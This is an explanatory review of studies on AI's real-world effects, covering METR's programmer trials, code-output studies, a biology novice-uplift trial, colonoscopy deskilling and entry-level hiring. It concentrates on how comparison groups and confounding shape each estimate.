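METR began a second experiment in August 2025, using the same method and newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| | Change in task time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| New developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

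The estimated effect for returning developers went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% time saving in less than a year, although both intervals in the second experiment include zero. METR thought AI probably did speed developers up more by early 2026, but called its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours alone. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

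An invented example shows how withholding tasks affects the estimate. A developer has 100 tasks that would each take her two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to 60 of them but cuts the other 40 to half an hour each.

| Tasks she submits | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change the trial would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 200 | 140 | −30% |
| 60 ordinary tasks and 10 that suit AI | 140 | 125 | −11% |
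| 60 ordinary tasks only | 120 | 120 | 0% |

The coin flip works perfectly in every row, and each figure is correct for the tasks in that row. But if the developer leaves most of the tasks that suit AI out of the trial, the trial misses most of AI's benefit.

A different bias arises when developers abandon tasks after the coin flip. One participant in METR's experiment finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Suppose half of a developer's tasks take one hour without AI and half take three, and AI shortens all of them by a quarter. The averages should be two hours without AI and one and a half with it. If he gives up on every long task he must do without AI, the average for the tasks he finishes without it falls to one hour. AI then appears to make his tasks 50% longer, although it shortens them by 25%.

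Timekeeping had also become unreliable, because some developers started an AI agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. If someone has two tasks running during the same hour and records an hour for each, the log overstates the time worked by an hour.

METR concluded that its estimates probably understated the benefit. This is plausible, but it depends on developers having withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most. The first trial had shown that developers could badly misjudge AI's effect, though they may still have known which tasks suited it best. Nobody can tell from the data how much to adjust the estimates.

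The first trial showed why self-reports cannot replace an experiment, and the second showed how popularity can spoil one. The comparison group in the Women's Health Initiative was also weakened because some women on placebo got hormones from their doctors, but investigators could still follow everyone they had randomized. METR has no outcomes for the many people and tasks it lost before randomization.

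METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and experiments in which it chooses the tasks. It could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each developer used AI for everything or for nothing. Developers withholding tasks would then be less of a problem, but even fewer might agree to take part, and the comparison would be less precise. None of these designs would be suitable for studying a failure that develops slowly. If developers will not give up AI for half of their tasks in a paid study, it would be much harder to recruit them for a trial that forbids it for two years.

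### Estimating the missing comparison

METR has since tried cheaper ways to estimate how long work would have taken without AI. In a February post, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the author compared these estimates with the time people actually spent. The work appeared to go between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI, but the author believed the true gain was substantially lower.

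One reason is that people choose different tasks when AI makes some of them faster, as METR (2026) explained in a May post on task substitution. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken her ten by hand. Suppose also that she would not have built it without AI, and that it is worth only as much to her as two hours of her other work. She gained the equivalent of one hour, but comparing the two times would overstate her gain as nine. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the same warning about its own estimate from coding records, which it says falls short of causal evidence.

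Survey results also depend on whether people are asked about speed or value. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Respondents also estimated their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's first trial found a slowdown in a different group of people at about that time.

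METR had several reasons to distrust the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value.

In July, METR (2026) considered Anthropic's figure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic models, this increase would mean that coding agents had at least doubled the output of the company's researchers, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. The first trial gives reason to doubt that assumption, because developers with AI wrote more lines for the same tasks without finishing sooner.

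### One company's pull requests

A company whose staff all want AI can still compare their output before and after they start using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it is added to the product. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of when most of those developers had used AI.

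Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues who were less exposed to it. This removes fixed differences between developers, which matters because early adopters were far more productive than others even before they used AI.

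| Estimate | Increase in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Raw change from early 2025 to April 2026 | 109% |
| Preferred model, at the usage level of April 2026 | 46% |
| Average change after adoption, compared with colleagues in the same months | 22% |
| The same, compared only with developers who had not yet adopted AI | 14% or 18%, depending on the method |
| Immediate change at adoption, in the preferred model | 12% |

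Most of the 46% comes from a link between a developer's output and how much AI-written code they had already accumulated. He and colleagues treat that link as an association, because developers who produce more also accumulate more AI-written code. The two estimates in the fourth row were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

He and colleagues think those two estimates are too low because both attribute the company's rapid growth in early 2026 to the calendar instead of AI. They may be right, but the records are not enough to tell. Only 113 of the 564 developers in the analysis never adopted AI, so the comparison group had shrunk here too, though not because anyone refused to take part in an experiment. Those 113 may also have differed from their colleagues in how their work was changing. During the same months, the company also got new AI models, used them more heavily and pursued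 its target. When the researchers pretended that a model had come out in August 2025, when none had, they found an effect as large as for the real releases.

Developers could also have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but they mostly seem not to have done so. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the additional ones were more often new features and bug fixes than routine maintenance. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The count still leaves out design, meetings and mentoring, and does not show whether the added code was useful.

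It also leaves out the work that moved to other people. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews grew from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But code that nobody understands well may cause trouble only when someone has to change it years later, and the records end ten months after the target began.

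### Code written and software released

The estimated effect of AI coding tools is much smaller when researchers count output at a later stage of production. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. It covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that finish tasks on their own. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

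| What the researchers counted | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to bottlenecks. AI can produce code quickly, but people still have to review it, fit it together and decide when it is ready. They also found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps might be poor, or people might need longer to discover them.

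Many developers who appear not to use AI may use it privately, so the researchers matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier. This gives a cleaner unexposed group, but anything else that changed during the year could affect the comparison. Developers may also adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy project. The researchers reduced this problem by requiring both people in a pair to have been similarly active beforehand and on the adoption date. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a negative control.

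Releases are closer to what users want than lines of code are, but one release may contain a year of improvements and another only a corrected typo. The study could measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and it did not cover software that companies build for internal use.

Another observational study found a far smaller effect, even on coding activity. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers, in which a classifier identified Python functions that AI had probably written. It attributes a 3.6% increase in quarterly code contributions to AI. Both studies could be roughly right, since they identified AI use differently and estimated different things. But someone asking whether AI had made programmers more productive could cite 3.6%, 30% or 180%, all from large sets of real records.

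METR's first trial avoided this ambiguity by setting the tasks in advance and measuring how long they took. But it covered 16 people using tools that developers have since replaced, whereas the usage records cover thousands of people and continue into 2026. The records are better for tracing where the extra code goes, such as to overloaded reviewers, than for showing how much of it AI caused.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

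The second 2025 trial tested whether AI models could help untrained people acquire laboratory skills that they might misuse, a concern raised when models began to outperform experts on written biology tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The participants spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks without human guidance. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

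The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a risk ratio of 0.79 (0.24–2.62).

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

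| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with AI. A rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes, but there were four. The trial provides weaker evidence about the relative effect of AI, because so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues calculated that this left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval.

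There were also signs of a modest benefit. The AI group got further through most of the work, and an analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (0.74–2.62). The researchers designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The effect looks much smaller than on computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such tests as novices with only the internet.

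Experience with AI changed people's beliefs more in this trial than it had among the programmers. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

Only 4 of the 76 people in the trial's comparison group, the internet group, reported any use of AI, and 128 of the 153 participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The study supplied the devices, blocked AI on those used by the internet group, and paid participants by the hour with a bonus for finishing. The participants were also learning unfamiliar work, so they had no established habit of doing it with AI. METR is now considering short, intensive experiments of this kind for programmers.

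The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a co-author's post published by METR (2026). Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Its result describes models from mid-2025, and newer models or more skilled users might do better. The co-author suggests running a similar trial about every six months to check the cheaper tests that developers use for each new model. He limits the proposal to models whose safeguards a developer can still tighten after release, and to cases where a few months of higher risk would be tolerable.

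Waiting for real misuse instead of running the trial would be unethical, because the first informative event might be a catastrophe. Even then, investigators might not know whether the person responsible would have succeeded without AI. Developers can search their logs for suspicious requests, which may help them stop an attempt, but the logs do not show what the same person could have done with a search engine.

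People would also learn very little from an absence of disasters. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI increased beginners' success from 5% to 25%. The chance of a year without such an outbreak would be 99.7% in the first case and 99.3% in the second, so such a year would hardly help anyone tell the two cases apart.

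## Loss of skill after working with AI

The programming and biology trials measured what people could do while they had AI. Another concern is that people who work with AI gradually get worse at doing the same work without it. This would matter when the AI is unavailable, and when someone has to notice its mistakes. Researchers have studied this loss of skill by observing doctors at work and by running randomized trials, mostly with learners.

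### Colonoscopy in four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Several companies sell AI systems that mark suspicious growths on the screen.

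*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial. The trial switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

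| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most. They suspect that doctors come to rely on the AI's markings and look less carefully without them.

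van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest a more benign explanation. Doctors may practise spotting growths less because the AI does it reliably, and pay more attention to other parts of the examination. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let unaided skills lapse.

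### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after study uses an earlier period as its comparison group. Because the same doctors appear in both periods, lasting differences between doctors cannot explain the result, but any other change between autumn and winter could.

The biggest known change was a rise in diagnostic colonoscopies, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more people with symptoms or other medical reasons from their waiting lists. These additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, if clinics had already seen the more urgent cases. Doctors may also have hurried, although their workload need not have grown, since they were no longer doing screening colonoscopies. The investigators had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel,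 which would have helped show whether they hurried.

The recorded differences between patients explain very little of the fall in detection. Adjusting for age and sex left the odds ratio almost unchanged, at 0.69 (0.53–0.89). Age was the strongest predictor, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. For age alone to lower detection by 6 points, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out, because the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

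The results with AI on are also hard to explain by loss of skill alone. A meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. In the Polish clinics, however, doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, though this difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, 0.63–1.02). Perhaps the doctors had become so much less attentive that the AI only partly made up for it. Or perhaps the winter patients simply had fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rates both with and without AI.

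Regression to the mean is another possibility. A clinic with an unusually high detection rate in one period will tend to have a rate closer to average in the next, even if its doctors haven't changed. The clinic with the highest rate before AI also had the largest fall, from 39.7% to 27.6%. In the other three together, detection fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that chance would produce about 8% of the time. Leaving out the clinic with the largest fall is a harsh test, and detection fell in all four, but the test shows how much the result depends on one clinic.

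A comparison with similar clinics that didn't use AI would have made the study much more convincing. The suspension of screening affected the whole country, so a difference-in-differences analysis could have subtracted the change in those clinics from the change in the clinics with AI. In reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and a third investigator, Yuichi Mori, called it hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

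### Why earlier trials could not see the effect

The earlier randomized trials compared colonoscopies with and without AI. They were designed to measure how much AI helped while doctors were using it, with unaided colonoscopy as the fixed baseline. But if the same doctors work in both groups, using AI on some patients could make them worse at examining the others without it, and the measured benefit of AI would then include their loss of skill.

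Someone who had only the later Polish data would conclude that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. But the earlier rate of 28.4% suggests that patients in both groups may have been worse off than before. Patients were randomly assigned to AI-assisted colonoscopies, but doctors were not randomized, and any loss of skill depends on the doctor's exposure to AI. Hospitals that monitor an AI model's accuracy would also miss the effect, because they are not testing how well doctors work without the model.

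### Colonoscopy studies that found no loss

A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that using AI reduces doctors' skill. Two other colonoscopy studies had more reassuring results.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The study of Norwegian doctors measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

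| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

There is no clear evidence that the less experienced doctors kept any of their improvement. After accounting for which doctors did the colonoscopies, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03 (0.79–1.34). The unadjusted results make it seem that they kept some of it because three of them, all with fairly low detection rates, did 299 colonoscopies in the first phase and only 56 in the last.

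This study had no parallel control group either. The less experienced doctors performed their last-phase colonoscopies an average of about 17 months after their first-phase ones. Without AI, they might have improved over that time, in which case an unchanged result could hide some harm. For the experienced doctors, the data are still consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

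*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on 53 doctors at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But there was no comparison group that never used AI, so the results cannot show whether the doctors in the study would have improved more without it.

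*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, reports that doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. It suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The adenoma detection rate could hide such a harm because it counts a 2-millimetre adenoma the same as a 2-centimetre one. But the investigators matched patients instead of randomizing them, and doctors are less likely to overlook a cancer than a tiny polyp, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the patients.

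### Randomized trials of learning

Most of the randomized evidence is about a related harm, which is that people who use AI while learning may never acquire the skill. But *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experimental study of cancer diagnosis, proposes that AI can train its users as well as assist them. It distinguishes how well people perform with AI from how well they perform alone afterwards.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment at a Turkish high school that randomly assigned about 50 classes, with nearly 1,000 students, to three groups for mathematics practice. One group used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as textbooks. All the students then took a test without AI.

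*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study by researchers working with Anthropic, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python code library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three online experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, 667 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with an assistant based on GPT-5. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems.

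| Trial | While AI was available | After its removal, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Practice grades 48% higher | Test grades 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Practice grades 127% higher | Most of the harm avoided |
| Shen and Tamkin | No clear saving of time | Quiz scores 4.15 points lower out of 27 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | More problems solved | 71% of problems solved, against 77% |

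All three trials found that people did worse without AI after practising with it. The fractions experiment suggests that missing out on practice is harmful even when the AI's answers are right, because its assistant had the correct solutions and people who had used it still did worse. Wrong answers are another possible explanation for the school result. PsyPost reports that GPT Base gave the correct answer only 51% of the time and that students copied its mistakes.

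People did not always notice the effect. In surveys, the students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less. The programmers who worked without AI, however, correctly reported learning more than those who used it. METR's developers mistakenly believed that AI had saved them time.

How people used AI also seemed to matter. Among the programmers, the seven who only asked conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had the AI write everything averaged 39%. The groups were small, and because participants chose how to use the assistant, the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor is better evidence that design matters, because classes were assigned to one or the other at random.

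Even in a randomized trial, excluding participants can make the groups less comparable. In their first fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. People with AI could pass this check by copying answers, so the rule removed 26% of the control group and 3% of the AI group. Among the remaining participants, the control group solved 74% of the final problems and the AI group solved 57%. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

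Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping their control group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the group used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did despite stricter warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) reports a more encouraging result from an earlier trial. Beginners who had learned programming with an AI code generator did about as well when tested without it as those who had learned unaided. A week later they did slightly better than the unaided group, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is one of the few trials with a delayed test, which matters because a gap measured right after practice may close or widen within days.

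### Months of real work against minutes of practice

The Polish study measured experienced doctors doing their normal work, on an outcome that matters to patients. If its result is right, within about three months AI weakened a skill that people had used for decades. But the study can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of other changes that winter. It also ended while the doctors were still using AI, so it doesn't show whether the loss would last.

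The trials have fair comparison groups, but they did not measure lasting loss of an existing skill. A programmer who does badly on a quiz after half an hour with an AI assistant has failed to learn something new, which is weak evidence about whether she would forget how to do work she already knows. The people in the fractions experiment already had the skill, but they had used AI for only 10 to 15 minutes. Their lower scores may reflect a lack of warm-up or a loss of patience that would pass by the next day.

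*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) is an attempt to combine the two kinds of evidence. Its observational data show that cohorts of users practise differently, in a way that is consistent with AI-assisted practice. They do not show that AI caused the difference, so the study cites Shen and Tamkin's trial as causal support. That trial makes the explanation more plausible, but an experiment lasting about an hour cannot show why whole cohorts came to practise differently.

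### A trial that could settle the question

To find out whether AI weakens endoscopists' skills, investigators would have to randomize doctors instead of patients. For example:

1. For three months, all the doctors work without AI, to establish their usual detection rates.
2. For a year, a random half of them use AI except on randomly chosen days, and the other half never use it. Comparing the two groups' unaided colonoscopies shows whether skill declines during use.
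3. For six months, everyone works without AI, which shows whether any loss persists.

This would take almost two years. Suppose doctors' true detection rates typically differ from the average by about 6 percentage points, and each doctor does 100 unaided colonoscopies in the period of interest. The trial would then need about 25 doctors in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, and about 100 in each group for a fall of 3 points. Adjusting for each doctor's earlier rate would reduce the number of doctors needed.

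Budzyń and colleagues propose randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works with and without AI in random order. These need fewer doctors because each doctor's results with AI are compared with their own results without it. But if a loss of skill lasts, doctors who start with AI will carry it into their period without AI, and the trial will underestimate the harm. A crossover trial is therefore better suited to detecting a temporary loss.

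Asking some doctors to work without AI for almost two years may be acceptable, because nobody yet knows whether finding the extra small polyps that AI detects reduces deaths from cancer, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. But once a hospital treats AI as standard care, its doctors may refuse to give it up, as many of METR's programmers did, and patients may object too.

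Once every doctor has worked with AI for years, investigators can also no longer measure how well they would have done if they had never used it. Investigators could still withdraw AI from a random half of the doctors for six months. If those doctors' unaided detection rose above that of colleagues who kept using AI, this would show that AI had suppressed a skill that could recover. If it did not, either AI had done no harm or the harm was lasting, and investigators could not tell which from the trial. A health service could avoid this problem by randomizing the order in which clinics first receive the tool and measuring unaided detection in all of them until the last clinic has it.

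## Attributing the fall in entry-level hiring

AI could also harm people who have never used it, if employers stop hiring beginners because AI now does their work. Economists have looked for this harm in payroll records, job advertisements and surveys. Several of these sources show that job prospects are worsening for young people in the occupations where AI seems most useful, but economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

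### The gap in US payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together they had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month.

ADP's records include each worker's age and occupation, but not whether anyone used AI. The economists therefore gave each occupation an exposure score that Eloundou and colleagues had published in 2024. Eloundou and colleagues used a language model to identify which of an occupation's tasks people could finish in half the time or less with AI. Software developers and accountants have high scores, while electricians and janitors have low ones. The scores don't measure how employers have actually used AI.

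The economists sorted occupations into fifths by score and measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | Three least exposed fifths | Two most exposed fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 22–25 | about +10% | about −11% |
| Workers aged 35–49 | between +5% and +16% | about +10% |

If young workers in the more exposed occupations had kept pace with those in the less exposed ones, every 100 jobs in 2022 would have become 110. Instead they became 89, and this 19% shortfall is the study's headline result.

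The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. The gap among young workers opened because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. This harm is hard to find through spontaneous reports because a graduate who never gets an interview can't tell whether AI was the reason.

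Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) do not claim that AI caused the gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

The study's headline figures also can't be compared directly across editions, because the measure changed. Earlier editions reported a relative decline of 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025, both from regressions that adjusted for shocks to each firm. The latest figure, 19%, is a simple comparison of employment growth. By that simple measure, the relative decline was already 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by 4 percentage points in less than a year, rather than the 6 points the headline figures suggest.

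Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the simple measure because it needs no modelling choices. The regressions have also become less stable. Since the first edition, the economists have added newer data and improved how they match jobs to exposure scores. With the original rules for choosing firms, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth has shrunk from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (close to percentages for changes of this size), and chance could now easily explain it. The estimate for the next fifth is still large, at 12.8 log points. The simple measure is easier to track over time, but it does not remove confounding.

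### What would have happened without AI

The payroll comparison is a form of difference-in-differences, the method that He and colleagues used to study one company's programmers. It removes lasting differences between the more and less exposed groups, along with anything that affected both equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring.

The 19% gap between the two groups measures AI's effect only if both would have changed by the same amount without AI, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Suppose employers had hired too many young people into exposed occupations during the pandemic and would have cut their numbers by 5%, from 100 to 95, even without AI. Then AI reduced the number from 95 to 89, a fall of 6%, and the rest of the 19% gap had other causes.

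Researchers cannot test this assumption directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together before AI arrived, and here they did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers' employment in the most and least exposed fifths, using firms with records back to 2018. The most exposed fifth gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, and has since lost about 30. The loss had roughly cancelled the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the remaining 17 points put the most exposed fifth below its 2018–2019 position relative to the least exposed.

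The economists argue that a decline that was only a correction after the pandemic would have stopped at the old level. This is a good argument against the simplest pandemic explanation. But if the two groups could move 13 points apart for reasons unrelated to generative AI, unrelated causes could also have separated them again later.

Higher interest rates are one possible cause of the fall in entry-level hiring. The US central bank began raising rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements in AI-exposed occupations were already declining before that release. They argue that the timing fits interest rates better than AI, according to a review from Brookings, a US think tank. Frank and colleagues (2026) found similar results.

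Interest rates explain the later timing less well, because the gap kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, which made almost no difference. However, their measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software or finance.

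Both explanations could be partly right. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that after Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for other causes, the decline among young workers was not notable until 2024. By then, AI systems were better and more firms used them. Something else may have started the decline in 2022, and AI may have added to it later.

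The next table shows how the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths depends on what the economists adjust for. It uses the firms with records back to 2018, and the intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Adjustment | Gap for workers aged 22–25, in percentage points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
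| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, but it is unclear whether economists should make this adjustment. If graduate occupations declined for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic's damage to students' education, then education is a confounder and the smaller estimate is better. But AI may threaten these occupations because it is good at what universities teach. In that case, the adjustment removes part of the effect economists want to measure.

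Overlap between the exposed and unexposed occupations is also poor. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35% of workers have a degree, so the data contain no unexposed occupations that resemble law or software development. Education is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, the least exposed grew and the most exposed shrank.

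### The same occupations went remote

Remote work is harder to rule out as a rival explanation. When people work from home, managers find it harder to supervise beginners, and beginners learn more slowly from colleagues, so firms may prefer to hire experienced workers. This explanation also predicts that employment would fall among young workers but not older ones, so the steady employment of older workers is little evidence against it.

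*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. It used the same AI exposure scores as the payroll study and measured each occupation's remote-work exposure by the share of its 2021–2022 advertisements that offered some work from home. Across 683 occupations, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they ranked the occupations identically.

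Suppose that there are 100 occupations of equal size and that remote work lowers the share of new hires who are junior by 5 percentage points, while AI has no effect.

| | Number of occupations | Fall in junior share of hires |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to both AI and remote work | 40 | 5 points |
| Suited to remote work only | 10 | 5 points |
| Suited to AI only | 10 | 0 |
| Suited to neither | 40 | 0 |

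The junior share falls by an average of 4 points in the 50 occupations suited to AI and by an average of 1 point in the other 50. An analyst who looked only at AI would conclude that it had lowered the junior share by 3 points.

Comparing occupations that are equally suited to remote work would correct the mistake, but the answer would then depend heavily on the 20 occupations in the middle rows. Among real occupations, bank tellers and receptionists have fairly high AI exposure but can't easily work from home, while family therapists can work from home but have fairly low AI exposure. If banks are closing branches for reasons other than AI, the analyst could still blame AI for the lost teller jobs.

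Lambert and Schindler first tested each exposure separately, and both seemed to matter about equally. By 2025, the junior share of hires had fallen about 5 percentage points more in occupations one standard deviation above average on either measure than in those one standard deviation below. When they included both exposures in one regression, most of AI's apparent effect disappeared. These are their estimates for 2023–2025, comparing occupations within states or regions:

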